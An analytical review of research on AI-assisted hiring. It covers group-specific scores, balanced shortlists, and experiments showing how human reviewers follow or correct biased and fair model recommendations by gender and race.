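If δ is 10, Δ is 2, σ² is 100, τ² is 4 and n is 50, the top of the fraction is 100 × 10 + 25 × 4 × 2 = 1,200 and the bottom is 100 + 25 × 4 = 200. The expected gap is therefore 6 points, compared with 10 when the score is group-blind.

This is again a weighted average, now of the reviewer's belief and the truth, with weights that depend on the quality of the evidence. In this example the two count equally. With data on 500 people instead of 50, the gap would fall to 2.7 points. With data on 50 people but a much more confident reviewer (τ² = 0.4), it would fall only to 9.3 points.

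An audit of the software alone would favour the group-blind score instead. If the employer followed the scores exactly, the group-blind score would produce no gap between the man and the woman, and the group-specific score would produce an average gap of 2 points. With the reviewer, the gaps are 10 and 6 points respectively. Gillis and colleagues proved that the same reversal occurs under much more general beliefs, provided that there is plenty of data and the reviewer has not ruled out the truth in advance. In large samples, the group-specific score also makes the reviewer more accurate, so the employer doesn't have to give up accuracy to get a smaller gap.

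The result depends on the reviewer overestimating the difference. If the reviewer in the example believed there was no difference, a group-blind score would leave the gap at 0, and a group-specific score would create a gap of 1 point. The reviewer must also be mistaken rather than hostile, because a manager who simply prefers to work with men has no false belief for the score to correct.

The theory also assumes that the data measure true performance. Employers often have only supervisors' ratings, and if supervisors underrated women, a group-specific score would present the supervisors' bias to the reviewer as fact. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that when the data are biased, leaving out the protected characteristic may be more accurate.

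Finally, the reviewer has to weigh evidence correctly, and experts don't always do this. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A reviewer who underweights a group-specific score in the same way would correct a false belief by less than the formula predicts.

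### Testing the theory on maths scores

Gillis and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,241 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for earlier test-takers, and earned money for accurate guesses. Depending on the condition, the average covered all earlier test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education. In three of the six conditions, the researchers calculated it separately for men and women.

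Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw gender-blind averages guessed that men had done better. Among those who saw gender-specific averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. These results come from weighting the profiles to match the real population of test-takers, in which fewer women than men had a four-year degree.

The results were different when the men and women in the profiles had similar ages and education. Participants given gender-blind averages rated men and women about equally. Gender-specific averages raised participants' guesses for women more than for men, which made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between men and women with similar profiles.

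The balanced comparison is the closer test of the theory because the theory defines the gap as the difference between people who are alike in everything but their group. On that measure, group-specific information increased the gap. This doesn't contradict the formula, because participants did not start out exaggerating the difference between otherwise similar men and women. The researchers think participants misunderstood how the link between education and maths scores differs by gender. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people learn from group-specific averages, but it didn't create the conditions under which the theory predicts that this learning will narrow the gap.

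The researchers labelled these results preliminary. Every participant also saw some kind of average, so the experiment compares two forms of assistance and can't show whether either is fairer than an unaided decision.

An employer that wanted to use group-specific scores would face a legal obstacle. Gillis and colleagues note that the law may prohibit using a protected characteristic as an input. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. A score that changes with the applicant's sex looks like unequal treatment, even if it makes the final decisions more equal. Employers sometimes go further and remove information that correlates with a protected characteristic. The theory suggests that this too could leave a reviewer's false beliefs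 uncorrected.

### Balanced shortlists and unbiased managers

A fair-looking recommendation can increase diversity less than hoped even when the manager has no false beliefs. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, a common diversity policy in jobs that attract mostly men. They found that the more the software and the manager agree about what makes a good candidate, the less such a shortlist raises the share of women hired.

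In one model, men and women are equally good on average, fewer women apply, and neither the software nor the manager is biased. The software scores every applicant and shortlists the highest-scoring men and the highest-scoring women in equal numbers, so the cut-off is lower for women. The manager then scores everyone on the shortlist independently and hires those above a single cut-off that ignores gender. The gender balance of the hires depends on the correlation between the software's scores and the manager's.

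Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the software shortlists the best 15 of each, and the manager hires 10 people. If the correlation is 1, the manager ranks the applicants as the software did and hires the ten best, all of whom are on the shortlist. These will typically be seven men and three women, so women make up 30% of hires, the same as without the policy. The women the policy adds to the shortlist have lower scores, so the manager rejects them.

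If the correlation is 0, the software's score does not predict the manager's opinion. The women on the shortlist have lower scores than the men, but the manager rates them just as highly on average, and so hires about five of each. Real cases fall between these extremes.

The manager in the first case would look biased despite applying one standard to everyone. Hiring 3 of 15 women and 7 of 15 men gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.43, far below the four-fifths threshold. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that employers may misread such a result as discrimination by the manager.

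The extreme case also requires the manager to be selective. A manager who had to fill 24 jobs from that shortlist would hire at least nine women, or 37.5% of the total, because the shortlist contains only 15 men. Managers were usually selective in the data Parasurama and Ipeirotis used, where the average vacancy had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the initial screening and about seven passed the first interview.

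Agreement between the software and the manager also lowers the quality of hires. If two screening tools are equally accurate, the one that agrees less with the manager is more useful, because it adds information the manager lacks. But employers often train software to imitate their recruiters' or managers' past choices. This makes its recommendations more acceptable to managers, but it can undermine a balanced shortlist.

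### Simulations with real applications

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how much this matters using records of about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. The records show who passed each stage, but not how highly anyone rated them, so they trained one model to predict from CVs and job descriptions whom recruiters would pass at screening, and another to predict whom hiring managers would pass at the first interview. They used the predictions as scores, calculated their correlation for each job in a test sample held back from training, and put the results into their theory.

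The average correlation was 0.43. In jobs where most applicants were men, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist, which was balanced by design, and an estimated 41% of those the manager chose. About half of the shortlist's increase in women's share therefore remained after the manager's choice.

| Job category | Average correlation | Women among applicants | Women among those chosen from a balanced shortlist |
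|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| All categories | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis conclude that balanced shortlists are least effective in technical jobs, where recruiters and managers can both judge hard skills from a CV. Their figures only partly support this. Engineering has the lowest final share of women, but it also had the fewest female applicants, and its gain of 13 points is the largest of any category. Finance and legal jobs started with the same share of women and ended within a point of each other, despite very different correlations. These averages may hide a pattern among individual jobs. Across 254 jobs, a higher correlation generally went with fewer women among those chosen from a balanced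 shortlist, but the outcome in that analysis is also an estimate rather than a count of women hired.

More women may be hired from balanced shortlists than estimated, because the software may agree with managers' judgements less than the 0.43 correlation suggests. That correlation compares two scores that both come from the text of a CV, whereas real managers also form impressions in interviews, which the software can't predict. The 41% figure is also for people who passed the first interview, so it applies to final hires only if the later stages favour neither men nor women.

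### Choosing a shortlist to complement the manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a *complementary* algorithm for filling a balanced shortlist. It still favors high screening scores and selects equal numbers of men and women, but it also predicts how the manager will rate each applicant and picks men and women whose predicted ratings are as similar as possible. The manager therefore has less reason to prefer the men on the shortlist.

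A further set of simulations compared the complementary algorithm with six alternatives, using one model as the screener and another as the manager. These simulations did not assume that men and women were equally qualified or that managers were unbiased. The complementary algorithm produced the highest share of women among hires, ahead of an ordinary balanced shortlist. Requiring the shortlist to match the share of women among applicants slightly reduced women's share of hires, because women in these records were already more likely than men to pass screening.

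The complementary algorithm caused little loss in the quality of hires, but this finding is weaker than the one about gender. The records contain no data on job performance, so the researchers generated artificial quality scores under various assumptions about how well the screener and the manager could judge applicants. The algorithm also depends on predicting managers' decisions, which their model did only moderately well. When comparing an applicant the manager passed with one the manager rejected, the model would score the passed applicant higher 68% of the time.

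An algorithm that matches the predicted ratings of men and women can narrow the difference by finding women whom the manager will rate highly, but also by leaving out men whom the manager would have rated highly. Because a balanced shortlist uses a lower cut-off for women, it may also conflict with Title VII's ban on different cut-offs for employment tests. Parasurama and Ipeirotis present balanced shortlists as an alternative to hiring quotas, which Title VII prohibits, but making the adjustment at an earlier stage does not necessarily make it lawful.

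The simulations also assume that managers judge candidates the same way whether or not the employer has balanced the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite earlier research in which people saw the supposed beneficiaries of affirmative action as less competent, including some who had not benefited from it. A manager who suspected that the women on a shortlist had met a lower standard might rate them lower, which would erase some of the gain. Only tests with real people, such as laboratory experiments on balanced shortlists, can show whether managers react this way.

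## Experiments in which people review biased recommendations

The effect of a biased recommendation depends partly on how much weight the reviewer gives it, which experiments can measure. Researchers choose which group the advice favours and how strongly, then compare decisions made with and without it. The weakness of experiments is that most participants are members of the public, who screen invented applicants and never have to work with the people they choose.

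### Picking three applicants out of five

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 US adults through Prolific and got usable data from 528. Each participant screened applicants for four vacancies, either all in high-status occupations or all in low-status ones. The eight high-status occupations, such as computer systems analyst and nurse practitioner, paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher, paid about $30,000 to $35,000.

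For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, depending on which comparison the researchers had assigned to the participant. The fifth applicant belonged to a different racial group and was plainly unqualified. His presence helped disguise the study's purpose, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him.

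ChatGPT wrote the work histories. A separate group of 40 people rated the quality of the histories, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union, which made race more obvious than in a typical correspondence study.

The AI was simulated. A green tick or a red cross beside each applicant showed whether the supposed model recommended him. Everyone's first trial had no advice. The other three trials came in random order:

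- Neutral advice recommended one White applicant and one from the other group.
- Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as real software might.

To set the moderate rate, the researchers ran the résumés through the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited. On average, the models favoured White applicants 74% of the time for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status jobs. Some participants saw advice with these preferences, and others saw the reverse.

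Participants completed 2,300 trials. The researchers removed 345 in which the participant picked the unqualified applicant. They removed another 429 because, early in the study, the neutral and moderate advice recommended each group at the wrong rates. This left 1,526.

Participants picked three of four applicants, two of whom were White men, so they had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers therefore estimated how likely participants were to pick both White men and only one of the others.

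| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured White applicants | High-status jobs: participants picked mostly White applicants | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White applicants | Low-status jobs: participants picked mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, favouring White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, favouring the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
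| Severe, favouring White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, favouring the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants' choices matched the moderate advice so closely that the researchers found no significant difference between them. Their choices were only slightly less biased than the severe advice. In the weighted average described earlier, participants screening for high-status jobs gave moderate advice a weight of about 1. They gave severe advice a weight of about 0.8, since they moved 41 of the 51 points from their unaided choices to the advice. The estimates for moderate advice are less certain because they rest on fewer trials.

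Human review therefore did little to stop the bias. White applicants were in the majority 90% of the time with human review, and would have been in the majority every time if the employer had followed the severe advice. The advice did harm compared with unaided decisions, because it created a strong preference in people who had shown almost none.

Participants were about as willing to follow advice that favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as advice that favoured White ones. White workers are over-represented in well-paid jobs, so for those jobs advice favouring White applicants would add to existing inequality, while advice favouring the other groups would offset it. Reviewers did little to correct the bias in either case, so the effect on inequality depended almost entirely on which group the model favoured.

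### What the 90% figure means

The result for severe bias became the study's best-known number. The University of Washington wrote in its press release that in such cases choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time". TechRepublic left out the restriction to severe bias and wrongly called the participants recruiters in its headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

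The press release is roughly right about severely biased advice. When participants received such advice for high-status jobs, they picked both of the applicants the AI recommended in about 90% of trials. This figure doesn't measure how often people follow AI in general. Without advice, participants picked both White applicants in 49% of trials, so many of those who followed the AI would have made the same choice anyway. The advice changed the outcome in a net 41 of every 100 trials.

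The difference in applicants' chances was also smaller than readers might infer from the 90%. In 100 trials with severe advice favouring White applicants, participants would pick about 190 of the 200 White applicants (95%) and 110 of the 200 others (55%), so the ratio of selection rates would be 0.58. With moderate advice, the rates would be about 88% and 63%, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, while the ratio without advice is almost exactly 1.

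The design limited how low the ratio could go. Someone who accepted both severe recommendations still had to pick a third person, and the only qualified applicants left were from the other group. The ratio would therefore have been 0.5 even if everyone had accepted both recommendations. If the employer had wanted to interview only two people, accepting both would have excluded the other group.

The experiment couldn't show whether biased advice changed what reviewers thought a qualified candidate looked like, although TechRepublic also reported that it did. The trial without advice always came first, so nobody screened applicants alone after seeing biased advice, and the researchers have no evidence on whether the preference would have lasted.

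### Reviewers who thought little of the advice

After finishing, 8% of participants rated the AI's recommendations as poor and 15% said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions, but these participants' choices had still shifted. When severely biased recommendations for high-status jobs favoured the other group over White applicants, participants who rated them as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly White applicants than they were without recommendations.

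Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severely biased advice that fitted the stereotype changed choices by only 4 points on average. This advice recommended White applicants for high-status jobs and the other applicants for low-status jobs. Severely biased advice that went against the stereotype changed these participants' choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may be better at resisting a bias they recognise, and that training should therefore cover unfamiliar biases too.

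The evidence for this possibility is thin. The analysis was exploratory, and 8% of the sample is only about 42 people. If they were spread evenly over the two kinds of job and the two versions of the advice, there would be about ten in each combination. Participants also rated the advice after making their choices, so some may have based their ratings on how closely they had followed it. The safest conclusion is that employers can't assume reviewers who say they ignore the software are unaffected by it.

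### Taking an implicit association test first

Some participants took an *implicit association test* before screening applicants, and the rest afterwards. In this version, people sorted faces or surnames by race and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status, as fast as they could. Someone who is quicker when White faces and high-status words share a key is scored as associating the two. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

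Participants who took the test before choosing applicants made less stereotypical choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black applicants was 13 percentage points higher and their preference for Hispanic applicants 12.7 points higher. When the choice was between White and Asian applicants, the difference was in low-status jobs, where their preference for Asian applicants was 12.6 points lower.

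The press release summarised this as "bias dropped 13%", which overstates the result. Taking the test first significantly changed how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs (p = .006), but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so if the test had an effect, it may have worked simply by making people think about stereotypes.

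There is also little evidence that the test made participants more resistant to biased advice. Its effect did not vary detectably with the kind of advice they saw (p = .62), in an analysis that included trials without any advice. The test may have nudged people away from stereotypical choices whether or not an AI was involved. This would reduce the imbalance when a model favours White applicants for well-paid jobs, but increase it when a model already favours the other group.

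### How far the experiment applies to real hiring

The most important limitation is that participants lost nothing by following the advice. The four main applicants were about equally qualified, and the researchers paid every participant the same $8.65. A participant who can't separate four similar applicants might reasonably use the AI's tick to break the tie. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close cases, but not that people will pass over a clearly better applicant on a model's recommendation. Close cases still matter because an employer with hundreds of applications probably has many of them.

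Having to pick three people made the problem worse. A participant who thought all four applicants deserved an interview still had to leave one out, whereas real managers can often invite one more person. The researchers recommend testing designs in which reviewers can choose as many applicants as they like, or in which the AI gives scores instead of ticks and crosses.

The trial without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change in later trials. This is probably a minor problem for high-status jobs, where participants picked mostly White applicants 49% of the time both without advice and with neutral advice, which came in random order with the biased advice. For low-status jobs, they did so 41% of the time without advice and 54% of the time with neutral advice. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it shows how imprecise the individual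 estimates are.

The low-status results are also easy to misread because the researchers used the label "congruent", meaning that the advice matched common stereotypes, for advice that pushed participants in opposite directions. For low-status jobs, the severe congruent advice favoured non-White applicants, as the stereotype would predict. The moderate congruent advice favoured White applicants because it copied real models, which favoured them for low-status jobs too.

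The researchers did not recruit professional recruiters. Many participants had some experience of hiring or managing people, but it did not predict how they responded to the advice. Professionals may not be much more resistant to biased advice, since those in a European Commission experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

The participants showed no clear racial preference when they decided alone, unlike many of the large employers that Kline and colleagues audited. People may discriminate less when they know researchers are watching, or when they compare applicants of different races side by side. The experiment therefore shows how biased advice affects fairly neutral reviewers, but not whether advice favouring Black applicants would offset a manager's bias against them or lead the manager to favour them.

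### A task with right answers

Other experiments give participants a reason to disagree with the AI by making some of its advice wrong. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five personnel-selection experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees, who received both correct and incorrect advice. The incorrect advice made their decisions worse. People can therefore follow hiring advice even when it does harm, although these experiments concerned errors in general and not discrimination.

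An older experiment combined wrong advice with gender bias. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used real biographies from the web. Participants read eight at a time and picked the four people in a particular occupation. If the occupation was surgeon, for example, the other four biographies described physicians. Each group of four contained two men and two women. The researchers removed the names, but pronouns still revealed each person's gender.

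The researchers created 200 sets of biographies for each of six occupations. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged every set without advice and with advice from each of three models, making 38,400 judgements in total. The researchers collected the judgements in August and September 2019, so the models belong to an earlier generation of AI.

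One was a *bag-of-words* model, which predicts an occupation from the words in a biography and ignores their order. Another was a neural network, which can use more complicated patterns. For comparison, participants in another condition saw four randomly chosen recommendations. The display looked the same in every condition, and participants saw only the recommendations, with no explanation or confidence score.

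Working alone, participants found 52% to 61% of the right people, depending on the occupation, when guessing would have found 50%. The two trained models found 78% to 89%. Participants found 61% to 70% with the neural network's help and 66% to 75% with the bag-of-words model's. Both models improved their results, but participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Random advice did not make their results significantly worse.

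The effect on fairness was less consistent. Peng and colleagues measured the true positive rate gap as the women's rate minus the men's, so a negative number means participants or models were better at recognising qualified men. An asterisk marks gaps that differ significantly from zero.

| Occupation | Unaided | Neural network alone | With neural network | Bag of words alone | With bag of words | With random advice |
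|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paralegal | 0.09* | 0.11* | 0.03 | 0.23* | 0.15* | 0.07 |
| Physician | −0.02 | 0.09* | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.07* | −0.03 | −0.16* | −0.16* | −0.13* |
| Professor | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Teacher | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The contrast is clearest for surgeons. Unaided participants had a gap of −0.06. With the bag-of-words model, the gap grew to −0.16, the same as the model's own, so human review removed none of the model's bias. With the neural network, the gap shrank to −0.03.

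For paralegals, the bag-of-words model favoured women by 0.23. Participants who saw its advice favoured women by 0.15, so they were fairer than the model but less fair than unaided participants, who favoured women by 0.09.

### Why one model's bias spread more

To look for an explanation, Peng and colleagues measured how often people's choices agreed with each model, which they call *conformity*. Participants agreed with the bag-of-words model's mistakes 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network's mistakes and 56% to 67% for mistakes in the random advice.

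Unaided participants' choices overlapped to a similar degree with those of the two trained models, so a closer match with the bag-of-words model doesn't explain this result. The researchers suggest that people found the simpler model's recommendations easier to understand and so trusted them more, but they didn't test this. Participants saw no reasons for any recommendation, so they would have had to work out the model's logic from its choices alone.

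Conformity can explain why the bag-of-words model's bias carried over into people's decisions about surgeons and paralegals, but it can't easily explain the results for random advice. Participants followed mistaken random recommendations about surgeons only 56% of the time, and the random recommendations had a gap of just −0.04. A weighted average of that and the −0.06 gap in unaided decisions would be around −0.05. The actual gap with random advice was −0.13, more than twice as large as either of those gaps.

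The neural network's results don't fit a weighted average either. For paralegals, the network had a gap of 0.11 and unaided participants had one of 0.09, but together they had a gap of only 0.03. This improvement would be less surprising if the network were unbiased, as Peng and colleagues describe it, but their results show that it had significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons.

They also suggest that advice people find hard to understand may make them reflect more and so reduce their bias. This could explain the smaller gaps among paralegals and teachers, where random advice seemed to help as well. But it doesn't fit one of the most important cases, surgeons, for whom random advice more than doubled the gap.

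Chance may partly explain these results. Each gap compares 400 women with 400 men. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two surgeon gaps would be about 9 percentage points. The change from −0.06 to −0.13 with random advice is within that margin, and so is the apparent improvement to −0.03 with the neural network. The change to −0.16 with the bag-of-words model is just outside it. The firmest finding is the 13-point difference between the two trained models, which had broadly similar accuracy and the same display. An employer choosing between them on accuracy alone could have ended up with either result.

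### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

In both of these experiments, participants could only accept or reject applicants. Participants in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) could edit the AI's scores, and they removed much more of the bias.

The 260 participants were German speakers, mostly from Germany, and 78.5% had no experience in human resources. They assessed applicants for two jobs, AI manager and software developer. For each job, they saw the photographs, ages, brief qualifications and scores (from 0 to 100) of eight men. Two of the men appeared to have a Turkish background, and each had a German counterpart with equivalent qualifications. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair, while the other half saw a score 10 points lower for the Turkish applicant.

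Participants could move a slider to change any score. Those who saw biased scores moved them about 25% further overall, mostly in the direction that reduced the bias. In one pair of manager applicants, they lowered the German applicant's score by 6.4 points on average and raised the Turkish applicant's by 4.7, which closed the gap completely. In one of the software developer pairs, they narrowed the gap by less than 2 points.

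These corrections removed about 6 of the 10 points on average across the four pairs. People who saw the fair scores also made changes in the Turkish applicants' favour, of about 1.6 points. Participants who saw biased scores left the Turkish applicants nearly 6 points worse off than that group did. The biased advice therefore had a weight of about 0.6, compared with roughly 0.8 for severe advice about high-status jobs in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

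The design probably explains some of this difference. The profiles were short and nearly identical within each pair, so an unjustified 10-point gap was easy to see. Participants could also correct one applicant's score without rejecting another. Real applications are longer and harder to compare, and a reviewer facing hundreds of them may not have time to adjust each score.

People could correct the scores without recognising discrimination. At the end of the experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked participants whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Only 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores said it had, as did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair ones. Those 15 wrong answers suggest that some of the 54 were guessing, or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

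People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. They may have corrected scores that looked wrong for particular applicants without seeing a pattern. If real reviewers do the same, they could correct some of the biased scores without reporting a problem, so an employer can't treat an absence of complaints as evidence that its software is fair.

After the scoring stage, participants saw two finalists presented as the algorithm's choices, though the researchers had fixed them in advance. The biased version never included a Turkish applicant. Excluding Turkish applicants raised dissatisfaction only from 50% of cases with the fair version to 60% with the biased one. When participants dissatisfied with either version picked a factor to give more weight, they chose previous experience more than twice as often as a wider range of backgrounds.

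Participants who objected to the biased finalists were more likely to have noticed the bias. For the manager job, 43 of the 83 dissatisfied participants reported it, compared with 11 of the 47 who were satisfied. Noticing the bias may have made them object, or having to give a reason for objecting may have made them think about who was missing.

### Whether prejudice makes people follow biased advice

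Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also tested for selective adherence. An earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had found that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned members of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If the same were true in hiring, people hostile towards Turkish applicants would leave the biased scores unchanged.

The results give this only weak support. The researchers compared three measures of attitudes with the size of participants' corrections for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant, a small one (0.16) between warmer feelings towards Turkish people and larger corrections to the scores for the manager job. With six tests, one result of this strength could easily be a coincidence. The measure also did not distinguish corrections that helped the Turkish applicants from those that harmed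 them, which is the distinction that matters here.

Participants with more negative feelings were less likely to report a bias towards Germans, but attitudes explained only 5% of the variation. The analysis included the people who had seen fair scores, for whom reporting a bias was a mistake, so the link may partly reflect a general readiness to suspect discrimination rather than an ability to detect it.

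Wilson and colleagues also found little sign that prejudice determined who followed the advice. Neither participants' implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status improved the best-fitting statistical model of their choices. These results don't rule out selective adherence, because participants answered questions about how society views each group, and someone can know a stereotype without believing it.

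Familiarity with AI may also influence whether reviewers follow biased recommendations. In a pilot experiment reported in *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot* (Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller, 2025), participants acted as managers deciding on promotions with advice from a biased or an unbiased algorithm. Those who knew more about AI relied less on the biased advice. Those with a stronger *bias blind spot*, the belief that other people are more biased than oneself, were more likely to follow it, which the researchers had not expected. Wilson and colleagues found no clear effect of familiarity, but they asked only how much participants had heard about AI in hiring, which is a poor measure of understanding.

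The job being filled may also affect whom reviewers choose. ZME Science's *Can AI help us reduce hiring bias?* describes an experiment in which 139 people with hiring experience saw an AI rank a man just above an almost equally qualified woman. The odds of their choosing a woman were more than five times as high for a chief radiologist's post as for a medical assistant's.

A reviewer's prejudice can also affect how much an applicant gains from a favorable recommendation. In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) showed participants male and female applicants for a leadership job in electrical engineering, a male-dominated field, with AI recommendations that the researchers had raised or lowered. Higher recommendations led participants to rate applicants as more competent and likeable, and lower ones led them to rate applicants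 as less so. But a high recommendation helped men more than women, and participants' attitudes to gender also affected their ratings.

These findings are preliminary, but they resemble the situation Ge and colleagues modelled. In that situation, a fair model widens the gap because a manager follows good advice about men more readily than good advice about women.

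## Experiments in which people review fair recommendations and balanced shortlists

An employer that doesn't want its managers to copy a model's bias could buy a fairer model or give the managers a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women. Either approach can fail if the managers ignore the fair recommendations or pick mostly men from the balanced shortlist.

### Professionals choosing between pairs of applicants

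In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues compared fair and discriminatory advice in an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire, and half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to.

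The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public in the two countries. In February 2023, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. They got 61 sums right on average, with a range from 18 to 120. They also decided how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and the loan grew to 300. They could return any amount, and on average they chose 108.

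The researchers used these results to train models that predicted whether someone would be in the top 30% at each task. The discriminatory models used an applicant's age, education, income, gender, nationality and interview score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. These models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models left out gender and nationality.

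"Fair" here means only that the models did not use gender or nationality. The researchers first tried to correct the training data statistically, but removed both variables when they could not get satisfactory results for the two at the same time. The fair models therefore resemble the group-blind score in Gillis and colleagues' theory. They could still have favoured one group indirectly, for example if men in the sample had higher incomes.

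Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair. In most pairs, the two applicants differed in gender or nationality. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to see the fair AI's advice and 477 to see the discriminatory AI's. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant. Those who got AI advice also saw an overall grade, with plus and minus signs showing how each fact affected it.

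The researchers warned the discriminatory AI's users that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might therefore lead them to discriminate. They told the fair AI's users that relying on it would prevent discrimination. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who started the experiment because they failed comprehension questions.

The choices affected real payments. A human resources professional earned four points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. A banker earned whatever the chosen borrower had decided to repay. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and payments averaged €6.00 in human resources and €4.40 in banking.

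### How the advice changed their choices

Working without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over otherwise similar Italians. Both male and female professionals favoured women. The bankers showed no bias by gender or nationality when they decided alone, so the overall results came mainly from the human resources professionals. Italian professionals did not discriminate by nationality either, so the bias against Italians probably came mostly from Germans working in human resources.

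The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. The discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men, and its users also discriminated against Italians.

The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had expected the fair AI to have more influence.

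The warning also seems to have had little effect on what people thought of the software. When the researchers asked afterwards how fair and accurate the AI was, people who had used the discriminatory AI rated it no lower than the others rated the fair one.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination. This is correct in that people using the discriminatory AI did discriminate against women. But the AI strongly favoured men and its users seldom followed it, so they must have removed much of its bias. An employer already using this AI would have made hiring less fair to women by dropping human review, while one without any AI would have introduced a bias against women by buying it.

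### Ignoring an AI and still being influenced by it

The two public summaries of the experiment give different impressions of how much the AI influenced people. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that people were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair. Both statements are true, since people largely ignored both AIs and were equally likely to follow either.

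*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes this behaviour as algorithm aversion. The evidence for this is that the professionals would have done better by following the AI. The table compares the performance of the applicants they chose with that of the applicants the AI recommended.

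| Group | Applicants the professionals chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Human resources, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Human resources, discriminatory AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Banking, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Banking, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Banking, discriminatory AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |

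The professionals who worked alone did no better than chance, and access to an AI did not improve results. The advantage of following the AI may be overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same group of applicants and did not test them on anyone else. The money at stake was small. At four points per sum, following the discriminatory AI would have earned a human resources professional about €0.84 more, and following the fair AI about €0.22 more.

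The participants didn't necessarily dislike AI, even though this is called aversion. They generally rated the AI as fairly accurate, but they couldn't learn that following it would benefit them, because nobody told them during the experiment how their choices or the AI's had turned out.

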